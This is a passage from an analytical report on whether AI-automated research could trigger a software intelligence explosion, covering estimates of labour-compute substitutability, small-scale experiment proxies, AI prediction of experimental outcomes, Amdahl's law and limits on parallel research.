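Whitfill and Wu put both versions into one model and estimated σ for each. They start from a moment when AI can fully replace human researchers. Algorithmic efficiency then follows the growth law, with research effort R given by a CES function of labour and compute. The number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, while the compute used for experiments stays fixed. The conditions for explosive growth depend on which side of 1 σ is on:

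| σ | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Past discoveries alone must make progress accelerate |
| Exactly 1 | φ + sλ > 1 | r must exceed 1/s, where s is labour's share |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r must exceed 1 |

When σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, so adding AI researchers cannot keep growth accelerating. Growth could keep accelerating only if φ were above 1, but then an explosion could happen with a constant number of human researchers and no AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

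When σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but the fixed input holds it back. With labour's share at one third, r has to exceed 3. Davidson wrote that at this value of σ the returns look comfortably high enough for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill disagree: cutting their estimates of r to a third, to allow for fixed compute, puts all of them below 1. (They need a result above 1, which is the same as an uncut r above 3.)

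These are conditions for growth that accelerates without limit. A σ slightly below 1 does not meet them, but research could still become many times faster before it approached the ceiling.

### Estimating σ from prices

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies changed their mix of inputs as prices changed. Let w be the wage and p the price of a unit of computing power. A company that minimises its costs chooses compute and labour so that:

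ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using twice as much compute per worker, σ is 1 and its spending shares don't change. If compute per worker more than doubles, σ is above 1 and the share spent on compute rises, while a smaller increase means σ is below 1.

The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, Google's DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The regressions use 27 company-years, although the periods listed add up to only 25. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business data provider, and include employees who do no research. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI until 2018, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each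 company was probably using, divided by their speed.

In the second version of the model, the input is N, the number of frontier-scale experiments:

N = x × E / T

T is training compute, and x measures how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn what would happen at full size. If a test a thousandth the size of the largest run is good enough, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise N, because they increase the effective size of experiments and training runs equally. To estimate σ for this version, Whitfill and Wu added ln T to the regression.

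| Data | σ for compute | σ for frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of σ for compute is 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace computing power and that an explosion is possible if r is above 1. For frontier-scale experiments, the main estimate is −0.10, which implies that labour can hardly replace them. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

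Both results reflect the same history, in which companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The price of a single computing operation fell steeply relative to wages, so the growing share suggests that companies bought much more compute and relied less on researchers' labor. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent more on experiments even as they became more expensive, which is what they would do if labor couldn't replace experiments.

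The estimate for compute is the less stable of the two. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error above 0.6, so the true value could easily be below 1. Adjusting the prices of compute lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, the threshold that determines whether fixed compute prevents an explosion. There is good reason to adjust prices, because better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the price of an experiment of a given capability has fallen faster than the rental price of chips. If the price fell more than the main estimate assumes, the same response by companies implies a lower σ.

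### The missing data on experiments

The regressions contain no independent data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for every company and year as one third of the compute used to train released models. They took this ratio from the one report they knew of, which put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training compute.

Later spending estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai imply a ratio between roughly 3 and 9, rather than one third. These estimates include synthetic data and other work besides experiments, but that hardly explains so large a gap.

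A wrong ratio of research compute to training compute doesn't bias the estimate of σ if it is wrong by the same factor every year, because the logarithm turns the factor into part of the constant. It does bias the estimate if the true ratio changed. Davidson suspects that companies expanded their largest training runs faster than their compute for experiments, which would make the estimate of 2.58 too high. For example, if wages rose a hundredfold relative to the price of compute while the ratio fell tenfold, the corrected σ would be about 2.1. In this example, the ratio would have to fall more than a thousandfold to bring σ below 1, so this error alone probably doesn't overturn the result for compute.

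It does much more damage to the result for frontier-scale experiments. If E is always T/3, then N is always x/3, and the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The algebra shows how:

ln(E/L) = ln T − ln 3 − ln L

The regression holds T constant, so only L, the number of staff, can vary on the left-hand side. An estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for training runs of a given size, staff numbers were 0.1% higher when wages were 1% higher relative to the price of compute. The estimate does not measure how companies change the number of experiments they run when experiments become more expensive. The regression explains 98% of the variation, partly because training compute appears on both sides.

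The same problem affects Whitfill and Wu's test for comparing the two versions. They point out that if compute in general were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change σ, yet σ drops from 2.58 to −0.10. But research compute was calculated from training compute, so a large change could appear whichever version was correct.

The study clarifies what the disagreement is about, but offers weak evidence for a high σ and almost none for a low one. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call its findings inconclusive and suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute.

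Other models still use values of σ taken from elsewhere. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, and tests values from 0 to 0.83. He finds that σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs. But his σ measures how well tasks done by AI can substitute for tasks that only humans can do, so this result is not evidence that experiments matter little.

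Whitfill and Wu's x may be easier to study than σ. They assume that x stays constant, which means AI researchers are no better than people at drawing conclusions from small tests. If x rose as fast as algorithmic efficiency, the same chips would support more and more frontier-scale experiments, and an r above 1 would be enough for an explosion even if σ were near zero. As evidence against such a rise, Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025) that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate.

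## How well small experiments and simulations stand in for large ones

The cost of an experiment depends mainly on how small a researcher can make it. At the mid-range figures given earlier, training GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, so testing one new optimizer on a model of that size would cost about the same. If a model trained with a thousandth of the compute produces the same result, the test costs $400,000. With a millionth of the compute, it costs $400. If a language model could correctly predict the result, the test would be almost free.

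### The extrapolation factor

The factor x in Whitfill and Wu's model measures how much compute researchers save by running small experiments in place of frontier-scale ones. If x is 1,000, the same chips can run the equivalent of a thousand times as many frontier-scale experiments (N) as they could if every test had to be full-sized.

Even a large x doesn't remove the bottleneck if it is fixed. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays the same, so N cannot grow unless the company takes chips from other work. Today's pace of research already includes the benefit of today's x. More AI researchers would propose more tests, but the company could run no more of them than before. If labour cannot easily replace tests (σ below 1), research effort still has a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed x affects neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion.

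This could change if x improves as AI improves. Suppose x grows in proportion to A^η, where A is algorithmic efficiency. If η is 0, x never improves, and if η is 1, each doubling of efficiency also halves the size of the smallest useful test. N then grows in proportion to A^η, while the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A. With σ below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits research effort, so effort also grows in proportion to A^η. Under the growth law, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(ηλ − (1−φ)), which rises only if r is above 1/η.

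| η | r needed for accelerating growth | Smallest useful test after a thousandfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No value is enough | 1/1,000 of a frontier run |
| 0.25 | Above 4 | About 1/5,600 |
| 0.5 | Above 2 | About 1/32,000 |
| 1 | Above 1 | 1/1,000,000 |

The last column assumes that x starts at 1,000. If r is 1.2, η has to exceed 0.83, so x would have to rise more than 300-fold as efficiency rises a thousandfold. Smaller increases in x would still speed research up for a while, because the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to x.

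### What small models can predict

The curve that Beam's developers fit to their baseline models is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a larger model's performance from the results of smaller ones. In 2020, Kaplan and others at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as a power of its size and of the amount of text it learns from. The part of the error that scaling can remove therefore lies close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, and researchers extend that line to predict the error of models that nobody has trained yet. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

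That prediction concerned a single training recipe. Comparing two recipes is harder, because their lines can have different slopes. Suppose the removable error is C^(−0.05) with an old recipe and 1.1 × C^(−0.06) with a new one, where C is compute as a multiple of that used in the smallest test. In that test the new recipe's error is 10% higher, and the old recipe could match it with about 15% of the compute. The lines cross when C reaches roughly 14,000. At a million, the old recipe would need 2.4 times as much compute to match the new one, and at a billion, 9.4 times as much. A researcher who ran only the smallest test would reject the new recipe. Several small tests could reveal the difference in slope, but only if they were precise enough to distinguish 0.05 from 0.06.

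König and colleagues point out that small runs alone cannot establish whether an extrapolation holds at a larger size, so someone has to train a larger model to check. Predictions also fail when other parts of the training recipe change, and several studies found that a scaling law held only while the mix of training text stayed the same. When an ability appears only above a certain size, experiments on smaller models can't show what would improve it, because those models can't do the task at all. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) tries to get round this by searching for a score on a 1-billion-parameter model that rises and falls with the reasoning performance of a 32-billion-parameter one.

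Researchers sometimes reduce the compute an experiment needs by simplifying the change they are testing instead of shrinking the model. To find out how much private data a model would memorise in its initial training, many of them add the data in a short extra phase at the end and repeat it several times. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so according to König and colleagues this test tends to overstate the risk. Another shortcut, estimating a benchmark score from a small sample of its questions, fails for the most capable models, which are the ones a leading company most needs to measure.

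Better design can improve some proxies. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) examines whether small models rank training datasets in the same order as large ones. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. With learning rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92. The lower rates make each small run more informative without using more chips, which amounts to a higher x. But the project took more than 20,000 training runs, so finding a better proxy can itself take a lot of experimenting.

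### Gains that grow with scale

Small tests would be most reliable if a good method saved the same proportion of compute at every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the proportion saved by the most valuable past improvements varied with size. An earlier analysis of hundreds of language models had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes produced that gain.

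The first experiments were ablations, which replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same error. On a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, most components saved less than half the compute. All the changes together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a leading type of language model before the Transformer was introduced in 2017. Multiplying the components' individual efficiency gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain was about 76-fold.

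The team then trained models of several sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether the savings changed with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes both models more compute. The savings from changes made to the Transformer after 2017 showed almost no growth with scale. Extrapolating these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold saving from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers.

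The second gain that grew with scale came from correcting a scaling law. Kaplan's team had advised developers to use most of any additional compute for larger models and relatively little for more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and others at DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, a rule called Chinchilla scaling. Later studies traced the original mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and partly to how his team counted parameters and set up training. The two rules gave similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested but diverged at larger ones. By 2023, the corrected rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

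Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it. For someone who still trained models with only 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period might have been just 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. (Cunningham and colleagues cite the same study for rates of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale.)

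These large numbers are themselves extrapolations from tiny models, and the team acknowledges that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction. The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used for comparison. As compute budgets grow, mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but they have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers and so show no progress by that measure.

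Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use, because an important method's benefit may look modest at small scale. But in their own experiments, models with fewer than 30 million parameters were enough to show both the Transformer's advantage and its growth with scale. However, the researchers already knew which designs to compare and had years of published advice on how to train them. An unfamiliar design would need tuning at each size before anyone could trust the measured rate at which it improves with scale.

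### Two readings of the history

Past gains may have grown with scale because better algorithms need large amounts of compute, or because researchers were looking for methods suited to large models. Cunningham and colleagues set out both possibilities. Most models of AI progress assume C = A × T, where C is now capability, so a better algorithm improves a model by the same factor at any level of training compute. To illustrate the first possibility, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative:

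C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the company obtains more compute. If this formula were right, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could make rapid progress only until A equaled T. We can't tell from the formula how close today's algorithms are to that point.

On the other reading, the pattern reflects incentives. Economists call it directed technical change when research follows whatever input is becoming abundant. Companies that expected to have far more compute next year had good reason to look for methods that work well in large models. They had little reason to look for methods that needed much more compute than they could get, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, companies might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as universities already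 do to some extent. A fast software intelligence explosion would then remain possible.

It is hard to separate these explanations using the historical record, because compute grew throughout the period. The ablations show that gains independent of scale exist, but those found so far are small. This is only weak evidence for the first explanation, because the experiments left out the choice of training data, for which one group has claimed a tenfold improvement.

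### Predicting results without running the test

Prediction and simulation take the least compute of any proxy, since they require only inference. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers and tested whether a language model could predict which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, the system was right 77% of the time, while general-purpose models without this training did no better than chance.

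In a comparison with the AI system, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs about language processing, with five voting on each pair. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time and the system 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, and each researcher spent about nine minutes on a judgement, so the result is weak evidence of how well a research team could predict after a week's thought. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in its training data. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach with 11,488 pairs and much smaller models.

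By October 2026, general-purpose models could make useful predictions without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five of them could predict the effects of 269 changes on the scores of small machine-learning programs. In 82% of cases, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they accounted for about half of the variation in the results. If predictions and results follow a bell curve, the model's top-ranked idea gives, on average, √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea.

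All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of 1.2. Some predictions were simply wrong. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large parameters as a harmful change, and Opus 5.5 agreed that it would do harm, but the score rose by one standard deviation. Each test ran once, for at most 15 minutes, so some of the apparent errors may be noise. None of the tests involved training a language model.

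*Language Models as AI Research World Models* covers larger experiments, including training language models with 100 million to 190 million parameters. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 experiments that used 171,862 hours on H100 chips, then asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of other experiments. In five settings, showing Claude earlier results from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.51 to 0.77. Results from other settings helped less, raising it from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison.

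Access to past results helped much more than extra reasoning. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at the lowest level increased it to 0.89. The weakest of 13 models with access to the results outperformed the strongest without them. This fits Sourbut's argument that intelligence cannot supply facts that nobody has observed, but it also shows that a company can reuse facts from experiments it has already run. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole collection would cost about $344,000, while leading companies spend billions on research compute.

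Researchers can also try to simulate an experiment's output. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on logs of past runs to predict what a program would print. When the model was given details of the data, software and time limit, its agreement with the real output reached 62.8%.

Researchers can also run the start of an experiment and predict the rest. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with descriptions and code. On smooth error curves, the best language model's predictions had 66% less error than assuming the curve would stay at its last value, compared with 62% less for the best curve-fitting method. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), the figures were 43% and 13%. No method reliably predicted which runs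 would fail.

In two groups of pretraining experiments, using the forecasts to decide which runs to continue saved 33.5% and 42.6% of the training budget compared with continuing the runs that were ahead at the time. The same chips could therefore support about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many experiments. This gain is useful, but an intelligence explosion held back by frontier-scale tests might need x to rise several hundredfold.

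Prediction is harder in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned recent studies in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 questions about experimental results. Language models answered 14% to 26% correctly and human experts about 20%. But the experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they thought impossible to predict without an experiment to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' judgements, but not the models', to decide which tests to skip. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer systems have since overtaken.

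### How errors build up over repeated selection

A proxy may be good enough for one decision but not for a long series of them. When a researcher tests many ideas and keeps the one with the best score, that score is likely to include some luck, so the real gain tends to be smaller than the measured one. Gains can also shrink as models get larger. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of the best optimizers fell from 1.4-fold in small models to 1.1-fold in larger ones. If a company adopted ten independent changes whose advantages shrank by the same amount, the combined gain would be 29-fold in its small tests but only 2.6-fold in the larger model. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements also overlap in practice, so the true gain could be even smaller.

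The same proxy also becomes less reliable as good ideas run out. Suppose a proxy correctly classifies 80% of helpful changes and 80% of unhelpful ones. If 70% of proposed changes are helpful, about 90% of those that pass are real improvements. If only 5% are helpful, the figure falls to about 17%, because more unhelpful changes pass than helpful ones. Since good ideas tend to get harder to find, AI researchers would need steadily better proxies to keep their decisions equally reliable.

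In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) studied logs of AI agents that repeatedly modify machine-learning code and found that helpful changes became rarer and smaller as a project went on. The share of changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth round on, and the average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. Language models also became worse at judging which of two proposed changes was better. At the start of a project, they were right 82.8% of the time when they gave a consistent answer. After the code had accumulated three or more successful changes, this accuracy fell to 56.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the models gave consistent answers more often.

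When the models saw the outcomes of a few similar past attempts, their accuracy returned to 83.5% and they abstained more often. Seeing the complete history helped less, with accuracy at 70.8%. But past attempts can mislead when the starting point differs. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve a model, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But this model already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 had correctly predicted this without seeing any past results.

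Occasional larger runs keep such errors from accumulating unnoticed. The developers of Beam, for example, train the next-largest model on their ladder with a batch of promising changes and compare the result with the projected curve. This can show that the batch falls short of the projection, although finding the faulty change takes further tests. It can't reveal a good idea that a small test rejected, because that idea never reaches the larger run.

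## How long experiments take and how many can run at once

A smaller test usually finishes sooner and costs less. But researchers often cannot choose the next test until they see the result of the last one, so the pace of progress depends on how long each round of tests takes and how much a company can learn from it. This would be true even if every run were free.

### Amdahl's law in a research cycle

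To test an idea, a researcher designs an experiment, writes the code, waits for free chips, runs the experiment and analyses the result, which leads to the next idea. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers about this work for *Automation of AI R&D*. They often spent a lot of time coding and debugging. Planning research directions took relatively little time but mattered greatly to a project's success.

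Suppose a round takes ten days, and AI speeds up the thinking and coding but not the queue or the run:

| Step | Today | Thinking and coding 10 times as fast | Thinking and coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea and design | 1 day | 0.1 days | 0 |
| Coding and debugging | 4 days | 0.4 days | 0 |
| Queue for chips | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Run | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Analysis and next idea | 1 day | 0.1 days | 0 |
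| Whole round | 10 days | 4.6 days | 4 days |
| Speed-up | | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |

If the queue disappeared too, the round would still take three days. A run that makes up 30% of the cycle therefore limits the speed-up to 3.3-fold, however good the AI is. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law, from a 1967 result about splitting a calculation among several processors. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific research:

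speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If AI accelerates 70% of the work, the work as a whole can become at most about 3.3 times as fast, however much AI accelerates that share. Doing 40% of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole only about 1.65 times as fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same effect inside the company. As Claude wrote more of the code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. Employees also produced far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. The queue for chips could grow in the same way, so the table's assumption that the wait stays at one day is optimistic.

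A small share of slow work can limit progress even when AI is very good at everything else. A contributor to the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* imagines 200 activities in AI research, ten of which AI barely helps with. If those ten are 1% of the work, progress can become at most 100 times as fast. The contributor accepts that excellent choices of experiments could partly compensate for slow coding or slow runs.

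*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* used this reasoning against the AI 2027 scenario. One of the scenario's authors replied that its estimates already allowed for such bottlenecks, though with great uncertainty. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic admitted misunderstanding what the scenario meant by a superhuman AI researcher, but still found the scenario's very high speed-ups hard to accept. Both sides can accept Amdahl's law and still disagree about how much of the research would stay slow.

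The law also assumes that research always needs the same mix of work, but data from Anthropic suggest that researchers can change the mix. Kwa (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI assistance. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code they produced. But Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

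From this, Kwa infers that researchers' total output rose about 2.8-fold, but that research and development as a whole became only about 1.8 times as fast, because it also depends on compute. Both figures are too high if AI writes longer code than people do or writes code that nobody needs, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis. The analysis also concerns how people divide their working hours, and writing more code does not shorten a training run unless the code makes training more efficient.

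Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar best guess that AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast if employees did everything four times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same result if employees cannot shorten 43% of the cycle.

### Shorter runs and parallel runs

Shortening experimental runs becomes more valuable as AI speeds up the other steps of research. In a ten-day round of research that includes a three-day run, cutting the run to one day saves a fifth of the time. If the run is the only step that still takes significant time, the same cut roughly triples the pace of research.

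Training runs can become much shorter. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an online contest, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as quickly as possible. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, and one of the early ones introduced the Muon optimizer. Leading companies have usually used such gains to train more capable models rather than to shorten training, so their largest runs still take months.

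Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so a run of a million one-second steps takes at least eleven and a half days. More chips can speed up each step by sharing its arithmetic, but they have to exchange more data, and eventually the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic.

A company can also run many tests side by side. How much time this saves depends on whether the tests need one another's results. Suppose one of 64 successive changes to a training program has ruined the model. A researcher can train the model with only the first 32 changes, see whether it works, and so rule out half of the suspects. Repeating this finds the faulty change in six rounds. Running several tests at once divides the suspects into smaller groups:

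| Tests at once | Rounds needed | Total tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 times |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 3 times |
| 63 | 1 | 63 | 6 times |

The fastest search uses more than ten times as much compute as the slowest, and running a thousand tests at once would be no faster than running 63. The growth law's exponent λ, which describes how much extra effort speeds up research, is about 0.63 when going from one test at a time to three, 0.43 when going from one to 63, and zero beyond that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that λ could fall in a similar way across AI research, because a growing population of AI researchers would first divide up the tasks that are easiest to share. A value of λ measured on today's research teams might then be too high for millions of AI researchers.

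While one experiment runs, researchers and spare chips can work on others. Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes as the counterpoint to Amdahl's, concerns using extra processors to solve a larger problem in the same time. Similarly, a company can pursue hundreds of separate questions at once and learn more per week, although no single line of research moves faster. This helps most when progress comes from many independent improvements, and least when each depends on the one before.

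### The slow corporations thought experiment

Nobody can yet observe a company whose researchers all think 50 times as fast as people. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* approaches the question with a more detailed version of the earlier comparison between OpenAI and a company whose staff think more slowly. It compares three companies with the same total compute, measured in years of work by one H100 chip:

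| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company's after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

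NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. Its 50 years of work represent one calendar year in which the AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people.

The argument starts with SlowCorp, whose staff have so little time that NormalCorp could probably match their total progress in a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should bring at least a tenfold speed-up, and the post's best guess is 20-fold. Someone who thinks AutomatedCorp would hardly be faster than NormalCorp has to explain why losing labour would slow progress so much more than gaining it would speed progress up.

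One possible explanation is that coordination gets harder as teams grow. The post allows for this by making NormalCorp's staff only five times as large as SlowCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times as large as NormalCorp's. If λ is 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger one, both give about a threefold gain. A commenter still thought a tenfold speedup was more likely than a 20-fold one, because 1,000 research groups working in parallel might each find the same 20 insights. The reply was that even with a pessimistic λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would make progress about five times as fast, and AutomatedCorp's workers also think 50 times as fast.

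Another commenter objected that SlowCorp would do badly for reasons that would not apply to AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week to use them, and a large training run normally takes longer than that. Companies have adapted their methods to today's ratio of staff to chips. If AI research had developed under SlowCorp's conditions, training runs might finish in a day, and software might choose most of the settings. A company with those methods would be a fairer comparison, but the commenter could not guess how fast it would progress. The argument relies on readers having a reliable intuition about SlowCorp, so this objection weakens it considerably.

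The post's most important limitation for the cost of experiments is that it asks readers to ignore any difference in how long computations can run, which leaves out the delay that Amdahl's law is about. Read literally, the table would let AutomatedCorp do a five-year training run, but in reality the run would have to fit into a tenth of a calendar year on 2.5 million chips. To researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, a two-week test would seem to last almost two years. One commenter therefore preferred to picture automated research as a larger staff with more time to think between experiments, and suspected that the benefit of extra thinking falls off quickly.

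AI researchers could reduce the wait by working at a smaller scale. In the discussion, the post's author suggested that AutomatedCorp could plan a final training run of about 10^25 operations, perhaps a thousandth of the largest it could run. This would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress but allow many more tests close to the size of the final run. The commenter who had raised the problem of near-frontier experiments called this plausible.

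### Trammell's limit on parallel research

A company that doubles all of a factory's inputs can at least double its output, by building a second identical factory. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because two teams may discover the same algorithm. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, bases a theory of automated research on this difference.

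Under the growth law, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast as long as λ stays above zero. Trammell finds this implausible, because no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

He therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which means the tools and methods for dividing research among many workers, coordinating them and combining their results. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, since engineers could test many changes at once. Another is Anthropic's system for running AI agents in teams. The scarcer input sets the limit:

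effective research effort = min(research inputs, inputs that can usefully work in parallel)

Two bottlenecks keep the second quantity finite in AI research. The first is the serial depth of experiments, the chain of computations that have to run one after another, as in the million-step training run. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each chain. The other is coordination. Researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and spread themselves across promising directions. The number of pairs who might need to communicate grows roughly with the square of the team's size, an observation that *The Novelty Bottleneck* traces to the software engineer Fred Brooks. A team of 4,000 has about 8 million pairs, and one of 200,000 has about 20 billion.

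AIs that do research may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and exchange code and experiment logs directly. One researcher whom Forethought interviewed expected large gains from fixing poor communication inside companies, but suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies would run anyway. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time jump when AI replaces human teams. Copies of one model also tend to share its biases, and he says that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did.

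Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast the limit rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the usual models remain correct. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate once but doesn't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

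Eth and Davidson's example of AI researchers writing papers can show the size of the effect. Take their fastest case, with r at about 1.71, and assume that only some of the AI researchers can usefully work at once:

| Growth in usable researchers per doubling | Time for tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (no limit) | 0.15 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.6 times | 1.1 months | 15 months |
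| 1.5 times | 2 months | 20 months |
| 1.3 times | 7.2 months | 41 months |

The returns to research are the same in every row, but the outcome ranges from an explosion within eight months to steadily slowing progress, so an r above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion. If r is below 1, an explosion is still ruled out on fixed inputs, because a limit on parallel work can only slow the process.

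Trammell does not know how fast the limit rises, and says researchers have barely studied it. He thinks that in the past a shortage of research inputs usually constrained progress more than this limit did, in which case historical data contain little information about the limit. He also allows that automation could speed up research in other ways, such as by making AI researchers more intelligent instead of more numerous.

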